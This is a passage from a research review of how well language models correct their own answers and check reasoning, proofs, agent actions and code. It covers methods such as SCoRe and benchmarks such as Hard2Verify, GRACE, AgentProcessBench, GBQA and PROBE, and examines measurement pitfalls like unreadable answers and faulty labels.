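| Fine-tuned on its successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| The same, plus examples of keeping a right answer | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Fine-tuned on wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
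| The same, plus examples of keeping a right answer | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Fine-tuning mostly taught the model either to keep its answer or to make small edits. With the last set of fine-tuning examples, revising an answer never changed whether it was right. Kumar's team also found that, as fine-tuning continued, the model became better at correcting a fixed set of old answers and worse at correcting its own new ones.

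SCoRe uses reinforcement learning on answers the model generates during training. The first stage rewards a correct second answer while keeping the first answer close to what the original model would write. This prevents the model from learning only to improve its first answer. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for improvement between them. The method needs an answer key during training but not when the trained model revises its answers.

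Self-correction lowered accuracy by 11.2 points before SCoRe training and raised it by 4.4 points afterward. Of that 15.6-point difference, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and only 1.2 came from correcting more wrong answers. The share of right answers that the model made wrong fell from 30% to 2.3%, while the share of wrong answers it corrected rose from 9.7% to 14.5%. The 1.2-point figure slightly understates the improvement in correction because the trained model had fewer wrong answers to correct. The CTRL critic, which was trained separately from its generator, also helped largely by reducing how often right answers were made wrong.

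Bao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Distribution Shifts of LLM Self-Critique via On-Policy Self-Play Training*, trained two 7-billion-parameter models over three rounds and had the critic from each round judge solutions from every round. Training improved the critics' accuracy on a fixed set of solutions but brought no lasting gain on the solutions each model produced in the critic's own round. The Qwen2.5 critic's accuracy on first-round solutions rose from 25.1% to 30.6%, while its accuracy on solutions from its own round was 25.1%, 26.2% and 24.8%. The other model, DeepSeek-Math, showed the same pattern.

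*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) studies a related problem, a "blind spot" where a model fixes an error in a user's text but not in its own. Tests on other people's errors will overstate how well a model with this blind spot can correct itself.

Bao and colleagues' remedy resembles SCoRe, but it also rewards each critique by the share of later corrections that succeed and penalises critiques of nonexistent problems. With Qwen2.5-7B, final accuracy averaged 78.4% over four mathematics tests, compared with 73.9% for SCoRe. The gain could come from better corrections or better first answers, and neither study trained models across a range of sizes.

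### Do weaker models repair more of their errors?

Li set out to measure detection, localisation and correction separately, and concluded that weaker models repair a larger share of their own errors. Each model first attempted 500 of the more complex grade-school maths problems in GSM8K. Li then showed each model its wrong answers and asked it to judge whether each was correct, identify the wrong step, and write a corrected solution.

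| Model | First answers right | Errors | Flagged | Repaired | Repaired with a hint | Repaired within three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% | 20.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.4% | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 15.5% | 67.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 12.8% | 60.8% |

Li calls the pattern in the "Repaired" column the accuracy-correction paradox and explains it with the *error depth hypothesis*. According to this hypothesis, weak models make many shallow errors, such as arithmetic slips, which rechecking can fix, while strong models make fewer but deeper errors, such as misreading the problem, which remain after rechecking.

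The single-attempt figures are weak evidence for a paradox. DeepSeek repaired 5 of 30 errors, and three more repairs would have brought its rate level with GPT-3.5's. If all three models had the same true repair rate, a difference at least this large between DeepSeek and the other two would arise by chance about one time in five.

The three-round result is much harder to attribute to chance. DeepSeek repaired 6 of its 30 errors, while the other two models repaired well over half of theirs. But repeated attempts also give a weak model more chances to solve a problem it sometimes gets right, even if it never finds its mistake. Li scored each model by the highest repair rate it reached over the rounds and tested only wrong answers, so a model that kept changing its answers would not lose points for changing right ones to wrong ones.

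The evidence about depth is even weaker. Li reports that 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation errors, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's, but each model classified its own errors. DeepSeek's percentages also can't come from all 30 of its errors. They fit a sample of nine, with four errors in setting up the problem, three in logic and two in calculation.

If strong models' remaining errors are harder to repair, that may be because the problems are harder or the answer key is faulty, as in the tests of critics described earlier, rather than because of the kind of mistake. If the key were wrong for 2% of the problems, up to 10 of DeepSeek's 30 "errors" could be right answers. If all 10 were, its repair rate on the other 20 would be 25%, close to that of the weaker models.

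Li writes that the hints hurt all the models, but DeepSeek's repair rate rose with them. The repair rates of the other two fell by about half. The hints came from the models' own attempts to name the wrong step, and Li doesn't report how often those attempts were right. Tyen's team used the true error locations as hints and saw clear gains, so inaccurate hints may well explain the difference.

Whether or not the hypothesis holds, the break-even rule means that DeepSeek can damage a much smaller share of its right answers than GPT-3.5 before self-correction lowers its accuracy. DeepSeek's repairs would add 1 point to its accuracy, so damaging just 5 of its 470 right answers, or 1.1%, would cancel the gain. GPT-3.5's repairs would add 9 points, and it would have to damage 13.6% of its right answers to cancel them.

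### Answers that only became readable

A grading program has to find the final answer in the model's text. If the text reaches its length limit before giving an answer, or the model copies a placeholder from the prompt, the program marks the answer wrong. If a second attempt contains a readable, correct answer, the score rises even if the model never revised its conclusion. Chen and colleagues set out to measure how much apparent self-correction comes from this effect.

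They tested Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, with up to two rounds of review. They then separated the change in accuracy on questions where both answers were readable from the change due to answers becoming readable or unreadable. The table shows the results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, in percentage points.

| Model | Total change | Both answers readable | Change in readability |
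|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | +2.0 | −2.3 | +4.3 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | +8.0 | −2.3 | +10.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | +10.5 | 0.0 | +10.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +14.5 | +0.7 | +13.8 |
| Gemma-4-12B | +4.0 | 0.0 | +4.0 |

Judged by total change, self-correction improves steadily with size in the Qwen family. Almost all of the apparent gain comes from readability.

The same effect can make self-correction appear to lower a model's score. Under an earlier set of prompts, which often caused the revised answer to be cut off, the 2B model lost 21.3 points on grade-school mathematics. With clearer prompts and more room to answer, it lost 1.7. Some of the losses in older studies might have a similar cause.

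A readable second answer could still differ in substance from the first. To check, Chen and colleagues kept the text of both attempts and forced the model to add a readable final answer to each. In the eight cases with the most unreadable answers, this removed 55% to 100% of the difference between the total change and the change on readable answers, with a median of 71%. The 9B model's gain on MMLU fell from 14.5 points to 5.3. They can't tell whether the remainder comes from real correction or from asking the model for an answer once more.

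Asking for the answer again was sometimes more effective than a full review. When the 4B model's first answer to a grade-school problem was unreadable, adding "Therefore, my final answer is" to its original text produced the right answer 63.5% of the time, compared with 19.2% for two rounds of review.

The effect might also explain why Claude 3 Haiku repaired more of its errors than it flagged in Li's test. If some of the solutions counted as errors were right but in a form the grading program couldn't read, the model was correct to approve them, and repeating the answer in a readable form would count as a repair. Li doesn't report how many answers were unreadable.

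Where both answers were readable, larger models differed mainly in changing fewer of their answers. On three tests given to all the Qwen models, the 0.8B and 2B models changed between 4.5% and 19.9% of their answers and lost accuracy in five of six cases, by 2.3 to 5.3 points. The 4B and 9B models changed at most 3.1% and stayed within a point of their original accuracy. Four models are too few to establish a scaling law, but GPT-4 also kept more of its answers than GPT-3.5. Increasing model size seems to reduce harmful changes more reliably than it increases successful corrections.

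Short trivia questions were an exception, where the 4B model gained 3.0 points and the 9B model gained 0.7. The researchers also tried a published method of telling a model to keep its answer if it is confident. This had raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 74.9% to 78.5%, but it barely changed the 4B Qwen model's accuracy and lowered the 9B model's from 89.5% to 88.2%.

### Reasoning models and larger models

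Reasoning models often check their work before they give a first answer, so a separate revision has less left to fix. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced CorrectBench, which compares correction methods on about 100 questions from each of seven tests of mathematics, code and general reasoning. The researchers count DeepSeek-V3 as a reasoning model because its developer trained it partly on a reasoning model's output, though most studies treat it as a standard model. Correction slightly raised its scores on some tests and slightly lowered them on others. It already solved 95% of the grade-school math problems, so even perfect revision could have added only 5 points on that test.

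QwQ-32B gained considerably on most tests, but its starting scores were strangely low. It initially solved 63% of the grade-school problems, while Llama-3.1-8B solved 82%. The average starting score across models was also low on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It was 18.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing among the usual four options. One self-correction method raised that average to 40.7%, the largest gain in the study, but some of that gain may well come from answers that became readable.

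CorrectBench also gives separate repair and damage rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a standard model. With a method in which the model writes and answers questions to check its own draft, the results were:

| Test | Accuracy before revision | Repair rate | Damage rate | Change implied by the break-even rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 32.3% | 31.6% | 8.1% | +18.8 points |
| AQUA (algebra) | 81.3% | 36.0% | 8.0% | +0.2 points |
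| HotpotQA (general knowledge) | 88.3% | 52.1% | 6.7% | +0.2 points |

The last column assumes that the starting accuracies apply to the same questions as the two rates. Claude corrected the largest share of its errors on HotpotQA and the smallest on GPQA, yet only GPQA shows a worthwhile gain, because Claude had far more errors to correct there.

Chen and colleagues also tested two much larger models from 2026, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's 550-billion-parameter Nemotron-3-Ultra. Across five combinations of model and test, review raised scores by 8.0 to 27.5 points. Where both answers were readable, the net change was zero in all five. In two cases Nemotron changed 2.5–2.7% of its answers, but it corrected as many as it spoiled. Between 22% and 49% of the first answers were unreadable, and answers to the longest, hardest problems are the most likely to run out of space. The readable answers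 therefore probably come from easier problems, so the lack of net change is weak evidence about whether these models can repair their harder errors.

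## Are the newest models still improving at checking reasoning?

Companies rarely publish the sizes of their strongest models, so researchers who want to know whether those models are still improving as critics have to compare release dates, general ability, or the smaller and larger versions that a company sells. Release date is a poor substitute for size. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and o3 in the same month of 2025, yet when Pandit and colleagues had both models label every step of the olympiad proofs in Hard2Verify, GPT-4.1 scored 24.7 and o3 scored 75.3. The obvious difference is that o3 is a reasoning model. When one closed model beats another, the cause may be more parameters, more data, more reinforcement learning or longer reasoning. Nobody outside the company can tell which, so the comparisons below can show whether critics are improving but mostly can't explain why.

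### Olympiad proofs

Pandit's team tested 29 critics, and the table shows the scores of some of them. Each score is the harmonic mean of a critic's accuracy on right items and its accuracy on wrong items, so random guessing gets 50.

| Critic | Every step | Whole solution | First error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 24.7 | 33.6 | 21.3 |
| o3 | 75.3 | 82.6 | 57.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 78.7 | 81.9 | 60.0 |
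| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 70.9 | 83.3 | 45.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.5 | 72.5 | 34.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 52.9 | 70.1 | 37.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 51.8 | 63.2 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.0 | 77.9 | 50.8 |

GPT-5 did better than OpenAI's earlier models on all three tasks. Among the open models, size made less difference than it had on ProcessBench. The three smaller Qwen3 models scored about the same on individual steps, and the 32B model was the worst of them at judging whole solutions. The weak critics failed because they approved nearly every step.

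Longer reasoning helped more than size did. OpenAI's open gpt-oss models have low, medium and high reasoning settings. Going from low to high raised the 20B model's score on individual steps from 59.7 to 70.9 and the 120B model's from 61.5 to 74.6. The small model at the high setting beat the large one at the low setting by more than 9 points. Taking a majority vote over up to 16 attempts at the low setting barely improved the 20B model's score. Pandit and colleagues suggest that this is because a critic has to check each step in turn, so it gains more from reasoning for longer than from making several short attempts.

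The form of the question also affected the scores. The researchers tried having a critic label every step and taking the first one it marked wrong, instead of asking directly for the first error. This raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 52.5 to 62.8 and GPT-5's from 69.7 to 75.7, but lowered that of ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B from 45.2 to 33.6.

The newest models don't clearly improve on GPT-5 at checking reasoning. The four commercial models from 2026 in the *LeanPRM* study scored 81.0% to 86.0% balanced accuracy on Hard2Verify. A year earlier, Pandit's team had measured 86.5% for GPT-5 on individual steps. The two teams tested separately, so differences in prompts or scoring could easily account for a few points. Still, a large improvement should have shown up, unless GPT-5 was already close to the highest score that the labels allow.

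Pandit and colleagues also had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 check their own proofs. The share of steps that each model judged accurately was usually higher than the share it had got right, which the researchers take as a hopeful sign that checking is easier than solving. But a model with no checking skill could match its own solving rate by approving every step, so beating that rate takes little skill.

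### Grading university and research proofs

In other studies from 2026, models grade proofs as a teacher or referee would. *QEDBENCH* (2026) compared seven model graders with human experts on university-level proofs, using more than 1,000 hours of human evaluation. Several models inflated the average score, including Claude Opus 4.5 by up to 0.18, DeepSeek-V3 by up to 0.20 and Llama 4 Maverick by up to 0.36. These are large errors on a scale where human graders gave the best solver an average of 0.91.

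Newer models still make such mistakes. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 made some significant errors when grading solutions to the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, and gave some models higher scores than human graders did. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) reports that frontier models miss critical errors in advanced proofs. It also found that the models' relative strengths differed between writing proofs and checking them, so how well a model solves problems doesn't reliably predict how well it grades solutions.

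Model graders can also be too strict. In *LemmaBench* (2026), which uses lemmas from recent research papers, the model grader tended to reject proofs for imprecisions that people would consider insignificant. Stricter grading would catch more real errors, but users would have to read through more trivial complaints.

The most direct evidence on size comes from *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), which compared four open models with two frontier models on human-graded competition proofs. The smaller models were at most about 10% less accurate, but up to about 25% less consistent when they judged the same proof repeatedly. With better prompts, Qwen3.5-35B performed as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers conclude that the smaller models have the necessary mathematical ability but don't reliably use it when given a general instruction to judge a proof. If so,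 part of frontier models' apparent advantage is that they need less careful prompting.

### Noticing an error and naming it

Checking a written argument against its sources involves less mathematics. In GRACE, by Pham and colleagues, a critic reads one or more passages, a question and a chain of reasoning. It labels each step as supported by the passages or not, and classifies each unsupported step as one of four kinds of error. These include contradicting a passage or attaching a true detail to the wrong person for factual questions, and reversing cause and effect or drawing a conclusion stronger than the premises allow for logic questions. In the test set, 49.5% of the chains with an unsupported step still reached the right final answer, so checking only the answer would miss these errors.

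| Critic | Finding unsupported steps (F1) | Naming the kind of error (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.5 | 72.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5 | 58.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 77.5 | 58.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 75.7 | 47.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.2 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.6 | 54.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66.9 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.6 | 35.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.6 | 27.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.8 | 26.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 71.2 | 61.2 |
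| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 68.6 | 64.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 66.0 | 58.0 |

GPT-5.4 beat its mini version by 12 points at finding unsupported steps and by 17 at naming the error. The 2026 Qwen3.5 models also did much better than the 2025 Qwen3 models. Going from 8B to 14B within Qwen3 added 7 points, while going from Qwen3-14B to Qwen3.5-27B, a similar proportional increase in size, added 18, so size probably doesn't explain all of the newer generation's improvement.

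Gemini 3.1 Pro led the best open model by only 4 points at finding errors but by almost 14 at naming them. Both leads may be too large because of how the test cases were selected. Three open models, the two Qwen3.5 models in the table and one from the Gemma 4 family, had disagreed about every case, so at least one of them was wrong each time. This selection presumably lowered their scores more than those of Gemini or GPT-5.4.

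Fine-tuning on 6,915 chains of reasoning labelled by the same three judges raised Qwen3-8B by 22 points at finding errors and by 34 at naming them. The fine-tuned 4B model named errors better than every critic that had not been fine-tuned, except Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of that gain comes from learning the labelling scheme, which the other models had to pick up from a long prompt. The benefit also varied with the kind of reasoning. The fine-tuned Qwen3-8B averaged 77.3 on factual questions, close to Gemini 3.1 Pro's 79.3, but only 65.1 on logic questions, where Gemini averaged 83.6.

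The prompt affected scores here too. When the researchers removed the list of error types and asked only whether each step was supported, Gemma-4-31B fell from 77.5 to 68.8 and Qwen3.5-27B from 74.6 to 68.7. Both drops are larger than the difference between the scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4.

The gap between noticing and identifying an error already existed in early 2025. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested models of that time on errors that experts had described in medicine, mathematics, science, law, programming and Lojban, an invented language. On graduate-level science questions, OpenAI's o3-mini rejected 95.8% of the flawed solutions but identified the first error in only 61.8%. It also rejected 44.5% of the sound solutions, so some of its correct rejections were probably luck. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet at identifying the first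 error (65.4% against 53.4%) and at accepting sound solutions (58.1% against 37.7%). But it rejected slightly fewer flawed solutions, so comparing only detection rates would have shown a decline.

Lojban was the only subject in which people still clearly outperformed the models. An expert correctly judged 92.3% of sentences about Lojban grammar, compared with 83.7% for the best model. Few people write in Lojban, so a lack of training text may explain the difference better than weak reasoning.

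### Errors in the actions of agents

*AgentProcessBench* tests critics on agents that search the web, call programs or deal with customers. People labelled each of the 8,509 steps in its 1,000 records as helpful, neutral or wrong. In one record, the agent accepts a customer's claim without looking it up, which counts as an error. Later steps that depend on an error also count as wrong until the agent corrects it.

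The best of the 20 critics, Gemini 3 Flash Preview with extended reasoning, labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but correctly identified the first error, or the absence of any error, in only 65.8% of the records. The gap arises partly because steps after a mistake also count as wrong until the agent recovers. If an agent makes a mistake at step 3 of 10 and never recovers, a critic that marks errors only from step 4 onward labels nine of the ten steps correctly but fails to find the first error.

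The published step counts imply that a critic calling every step helpful would score a little over 60%, which makes an accuracy of 81.6% less impressive. Llama-3.3-70B (54.4%) and Qwen3-8B (57.1%) scored lower than such a critic would. The researchers examined the mistakes of two critics in detail. Both approved steps too often and had particular trouble with neutral steps, whose value often becomes clear only later.

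Flash is the smaller and cheaper line of Gemini models, so the best critic here was probably not the largest. Extended reasoning raised the Flash model's first-error score from 55.0% to 65.8%. But the reasoning version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did worse than the chat version (57.5% against 61.1%). The researchers suspect that the chat version's training was better suited to long dialogues.

As in GRACE, training on the same kind of labels as the test uses had a large effect. Reinforcement learning on 800 of the records raised a model's step accuracy on the other 200 from 55.3% to 74.6%. A newer model may score higher partly because its training happened to include similar judgements.

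### Why did GPT-5 find under 5% of simple errors?

One result from 2026 seems to contradict the rest. *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* tested GPT-4 and GPT-5 on solutions from ProcessBench. On the grade-school problems, GPT-4 located the first error in 4.7% of flawed solutions and GPT-5 in 4.8%. GPT-4 accepted 91.2% of the error-free solutions and GPT-5 accepted 97.1%. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that GPT-5 is no better than GPT-4 at checking solutions.

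The scores are implausibly low. GPT-5's F1 in this study was 9.2, but QwQ-32B-Preview reached 70.9 on the same grade-school problems in a single attempt. GPT-5 itself had scored 69.7 at finding the first error in Hard2Verify's proofs, which are far harder. Flawed grade-school solutions have about five steps, so picking a step at random would find the error about 20% of the time.

The most likely cause is a difference in how the steps were numbered. ProcessBench counts from 0, so its "step 2" is the third step. In the original tests, Zheng and colleagues marked each step with its number before showing it to the critic. The 2026 paper doesn't print its prompt, but one of its examples suggests that GPT-4 was counting from 1. The problem is to find the tangent of 315°, and the solution states that sine is positive and cosine negative in the fourth quadrant, when the reverse is true. GPT-4 quoted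 this claim and explained the mistake, but called it step 3. The correct label was step 2, so the answer was marked wrong.

A critic that numbers steps from 1 instead of 0 will miss every label by one, even when it finds the right step. It can still accept sound solutions correctly, because the code for "no error" is −1 under either system. This would explain why the models located very few errors but accepted most sound solutions. The researchers present the tangent case as a failure to locate the error, and acknowledge that exact matching may undercount partly correct critiques. The numbering explanation is an inference, and it doesn't fit every example. In another case, GPT-4 chose step 5 where the label said step 2, because it had found a real mistake later in the solution. Subtracting 1 from every step number the models gave and rescoring the answers would mostly settle whether numbering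 explains the results.

The study's problem-solving scores look wrong as well. It reports that GPT-5 solved 30.5% of its competition problems, but Gemini 1.5 Flash, a much weaker model, solved 52.6% of competition problems even before the training in Kumar's experiment. The automatic grading may have rejected correct answers written in a different form.

These doubts also weaken the study's finding that models check a solution better when they can solve the problem. If models rarely get credit for locating errors, the checking score mostly measures how often they approve sound solutions. Easy problems are more likely to have sound solutions and to be solved by the model, so the two scores would rise together even if being able to solve a problem didn't help a model check solutions to it.

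### How wrong labels limit a score

A critic's score also depends on whether the labels are right. If 10% of them are wrong, a perfect critic disagrees with those 10% and scores 90%. More generally, suppose that a critic's true accuracy on yes-or-no verdicts is *A*, and that a share *e* of the labels is wrong, independently of the critic's own mistakes. Then:

measured accuracy = *A*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *A*)*e*

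The second term covers cases where the critic and the label are both wrong and therefore agree. With 10% of labels wrong, a critic with a true accuracy of 80% scores 74% and one with a true accuracy of 95% scores 86%, so a true difference of 15 points shrinks to 12. A critic that scores above 90% on such a test must repeat some of the errors in the labels, which can happen if a similar model helped write the labels.

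Labelling errors affect stricter measures more. If labellers wrongly marked a sound step as an error 2% of the time, a sound solution with nine steps, about the average length in Hard2Verify, would have a 17% chance of containing at least one false label (1 − 0.98⁹). On a test that requires identifying the first error, a perfect critic would lose credit for every sound solution with a false label.

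Nobody knows the true error rate of expert labels, but repeated labelling gives some idea. In *AgentProcessBench*, two annotators who labelled the same step agreed 89.1% of the time and discussed the rest. Both could see suggestions from three language models, so the researchers had a separate group relabel 100 of the records without the suggestions. This group agreed with the original labels on 84.1% of steps. The best critic agreed with the original labels on 81.6%, which suggests that it was nearly as consistent with the original annotators as other people were. Better critics might therefore score little higher on this measure, although they may have more room to improve at finding the first error.

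It can be unclear where an error is even when a solution clearly contains one. Recchia and colleagues gave a model the correct and flawed versions of each solution, labelled as such, and asked it to describe the first error. Its answer matched the experts' in 92.6% of cases for one set of mathematics and science problems, but in only 73.8% for the graduate-level science questions. Some of the mismatches may be the model's errors rather than the result of ambiguity. Even so, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 65.4% on those science questions without seeing the correct solutions, only 8.4 points below the model that had seen them.

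In medicine, o3-mini outscored an individual clinician at judging whether solutions were sound, but the correct labels remain in doubt because experts disagreed about the answers. The clinician matched the labels 57.7% of the time, while o3-mini matched them 84.2% of the time. Two other clinicians, who spent a median of 29 minutes on each question and could search the internet, chose the same answer to only 51.8% of the questions that the researchers kept as reliable. The questions were unusually difficult because the researchers deliberately chose ones that GPT-4 tended to get wrong.

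### What an audit of physics benchmarks found

The clearest evidence of how badly labels can fail comes from tests of problem solving rather than checking. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to examine six benchmarks, mostly by reviewing questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently got wrong. They sorted 308 apparent errors by cause:

| Cause | Cases | Share |
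|---|---|---|
| Faulty question or answer key | 194 | 63% |
| Right answer that the grader rejected | 95 | 31% |
| Real mistake by the model | 19 | 6% |

One rejected answer gave the tension in a rope as *P*/(3√6). The answer key had √6*P*/18, which is the same quantity, but the automatic grader compared the expressions by their form.

These shares don't apply to the benchmarks as a whole. For four of the six, the team reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt, and such questions are especially likely to be faulty. The same selection affects the tests of critics described earlier that use an answer key to collect strong models' errors. On PHYBench, one of the six, the physicists traced 56 apparent errors to 40 grader mistakes, 13 faulty questions or keys and only 3 mistakes by the model. A perfect critic tested on these 56 answers would approve at least the 40 correct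 ones that the grader had marked wrong, so it would seem to catch at most 16 of the 56 errors, or 29%.

Hard2Verify, GRACE and AgentProcessBench all have human labels for each step, so they are less exposed to this problem than tests that label whole answers automatically.

Correcting the materials and the grading raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 47.3% to 78.7% on one set of expert-written questions and from 32.3% to 87.5% on another, CritPt. Ansari and colleagues caution that the original and corrected scores aren't strictly comparable, because they dropped some questions and repaired others. On CritPt, the correction also widened GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro from 15 points to 33. Bad labels had hidden much of the difference between the two models, and they could also hide differences between the newest critics.

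## Are the newest models still improving at finding flaws in real work?

In the tests described so far, the critic reads one solution or one record and judges it. A person who reviews a whole program, a code change or a research paper usually doesn't know whether it contains errors, how many there are or where to look. Scoring is also harder, because a reported problem that isn't on the list of known errors may be a false alarm or a real error that nobody had recorded. Here, recall and precision count only matches with known errors, so low precision doesn't always mean many false alarms.

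### Searching games for bugs

Jiang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *GBQA*, used language models as testers for 30 small computer games with 124 known bugs. The benchmark works as follows:

1. A group of AI agents designs and programs each game. Another agent plays it, and the system adds features until that agent reports enough suspected bugs.
2. Three professional testers replay the suspected bugs and vote on them. They accepted 124 of 378.
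3. The model under test explores the game by sending up to 500 commands. It compares each result with the behaviour it expected, tries to reproduce anything odd, and reports the bug with the steps that trigger it.
4. GPT-5.2 decides whether each report describes a known bug. Its ratings correlated closely with human ones (0.90).

In one game, the player is supposed to collect three fragments of a key to escape from a haunted manor, but a bug lets the player make the complete key from two. A model can find this bug only by trying to combine two fragments and recognising that the attempt should have failed.

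The table shows the share of bugs found with 500 commands and access to the design documents and source code.

| Model | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.90% | 48.39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.26% | 37.10% |
| GPT-5.2 | 22.58% | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 33.06% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | 37.90% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 24.19% | 41.13% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.55% | 35.48% |
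| Qwen3-32B | 15.32% | 33.87% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.48% | 24.19% |

Larger Qwen3 models found more bugs, but extended reasoning made a bigger difference than size. The 8B model with extended reasoning found more bugs than the 235B model without it. With extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 found 25.0% of the bugs within 50 commands and 48.4% within 500, but only 35.5% within 500 when it didn't have the documents and code.

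GBQA doesn't score false alarms. Jiang and colleagues argue that a missed bug is worse than a false report, which a person can quickly discard. But two thirds of the suspected bugs in step 2 were not real, so discarding them could take a lot of work. All the known bugs also came from an agent's reports, so the list leaves out any bug that agent couldn't find.

### Is finding bugs a separate skill?

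Jiang's team compared these results with scores on SWE-bench Verified, where a model receives a description of a bug in real software and has to change the code so that it passes a set of tests. The models' developers report scores of 81.4% for Claude Opus 4.6, 80.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 80.0% for GPT-5.2. On GBQA, the team reports 48.39%, 33.06% and 22.58% for the same models. The researchers see a fundamental gap between fixing a known bug and discovering an unknown one.

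Some of the spread comes from the settings, since Claude's figure is with extended reasoning and GPT-5.2's is without it. When neither model uses it, Claude still leads by 15 points. Extended reasoning added between 5 and 19 points for the models that Jiang's team tested both ways, so a similar gain would put GPT-5.2 between 27% and 41%. The Gemini figure is uncertain because the main results list the same 33.06% under Gemini 3 Pro, the earlier version.

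SWE-bench Verified could hardly have separated the three models anyway, because scores were already close to the ceiling and some of the tests were faulty. Faulty tests can hide differences between models, just as wrong labels can. *BenchChecker* (2026) applied a credibility filter that left 174 of the 500 problems. One leading system's score fell only from 78.8% to 74.7% overall, but from 45% to 36% on problems rated at one to four hours of work. Only 25 of those longer problems remained after filtering.

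DeepSeek-R1 is better evidence that a model's ability to find bugs can differ from its ability to fix them. It scored only 57.6% on SWE-bench Verified but found more of the game bugs than GPT-5.2 did, although it also had the benefit of long reasoning. A high score for fixing bugs doesn't guarantee a high score for finding them. To show that finding bugs is a separate skill, researchers would have to compare models at the same settings, using a bug-fixing test on which scores can still rise.

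In a small case study, fixing bugs was easier than finding them. Claude Opus 4.6 found all three known bugs in the haunted-manor game over three sessions, and a coding agent using the same model fixed every one reported.

### Whole software projects

Real software has no complete list of bugs, so *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) used 2,457 bugs that maintainers of 20 open-source projects fixed in the 18 months after 1 January 2025. Models searched each project's code as it stood on that date. A report counted as a match if another model judged that fixing the reported problem would also fix the known bug.

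When the researchers asked a coding agent to audit a whole project in one session, it found less than 1% of the known bugs. They then divided the projects into 740 small groups of files and ran a separate session on each, with background information about the project. With this method, GPT-5.6 Luna's recall rose from 0.9% to 7.6%, while its precision fell from 32.3% to 7.0%. The change affected recall more than any difference between the models did. The table shows results with the new method.

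| Model | Reasoning setting | Recall | Precision | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Medium | 11.0% | 6.9% | 4,204 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Low | 5.3% | 6.5% | 2,027 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Medium | 7.6% | 7.0% | 2,774 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Extra high | 17.3% | 7.1% | 6,636 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Low | 11.4% | 7.5% | 3,903 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Medium | 16.9% | 6.7% | 6,675 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | 20.8% | 6.7% | 8,285 |
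| Claude Sonnet 5 | Medium | 7.9% | 5.8% | 3,472 |

At the medium reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol found more of the known bugs than the older GPT-5.4, with about the same precision. Longer reasoning had the same effect. Across all runs, recall rose almost in line with the number of reports (a correlation of 0.94). Luna at its highest setting matched Sol at medium for about a fifth of the cost, so a cheaper model with more reasoning could replace a stronger one on this task.

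Most of the unmatched reports seem to describe real bugs, so false alarms are a much smaller problem than precision figures such as 7% suggest. A panel of language models, instructed to demonstrate each bug by running the code, confirmed 84% of the unmatched reports that the researchers sampled. The researchers also graded 180 reports themselves and, leaving out undecided cases, agreed with the panel 93% of the time. The panel confirmed 64–73% of the reports from Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Muse Spark 1.3, and 89–95% of those from the other models.

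The models mostly found different bugs from those maintainers fixed. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 18.5% of the models' reports but 9.9% of the maintainers' fixes. Missing code for a kind of input the program should support made up 7.7% of the reports and 18.0% of the fixes. Paina and colleagues estimate that maintainers, at their current pace, would leave more than two thirds of the models' valid finds unfixed for at least ten years. Even a program that found exactly the bugs maintainers would fix within five to ten years would reach only 26–47% precision on this test, because maintainers have yet to make many of those fixes.

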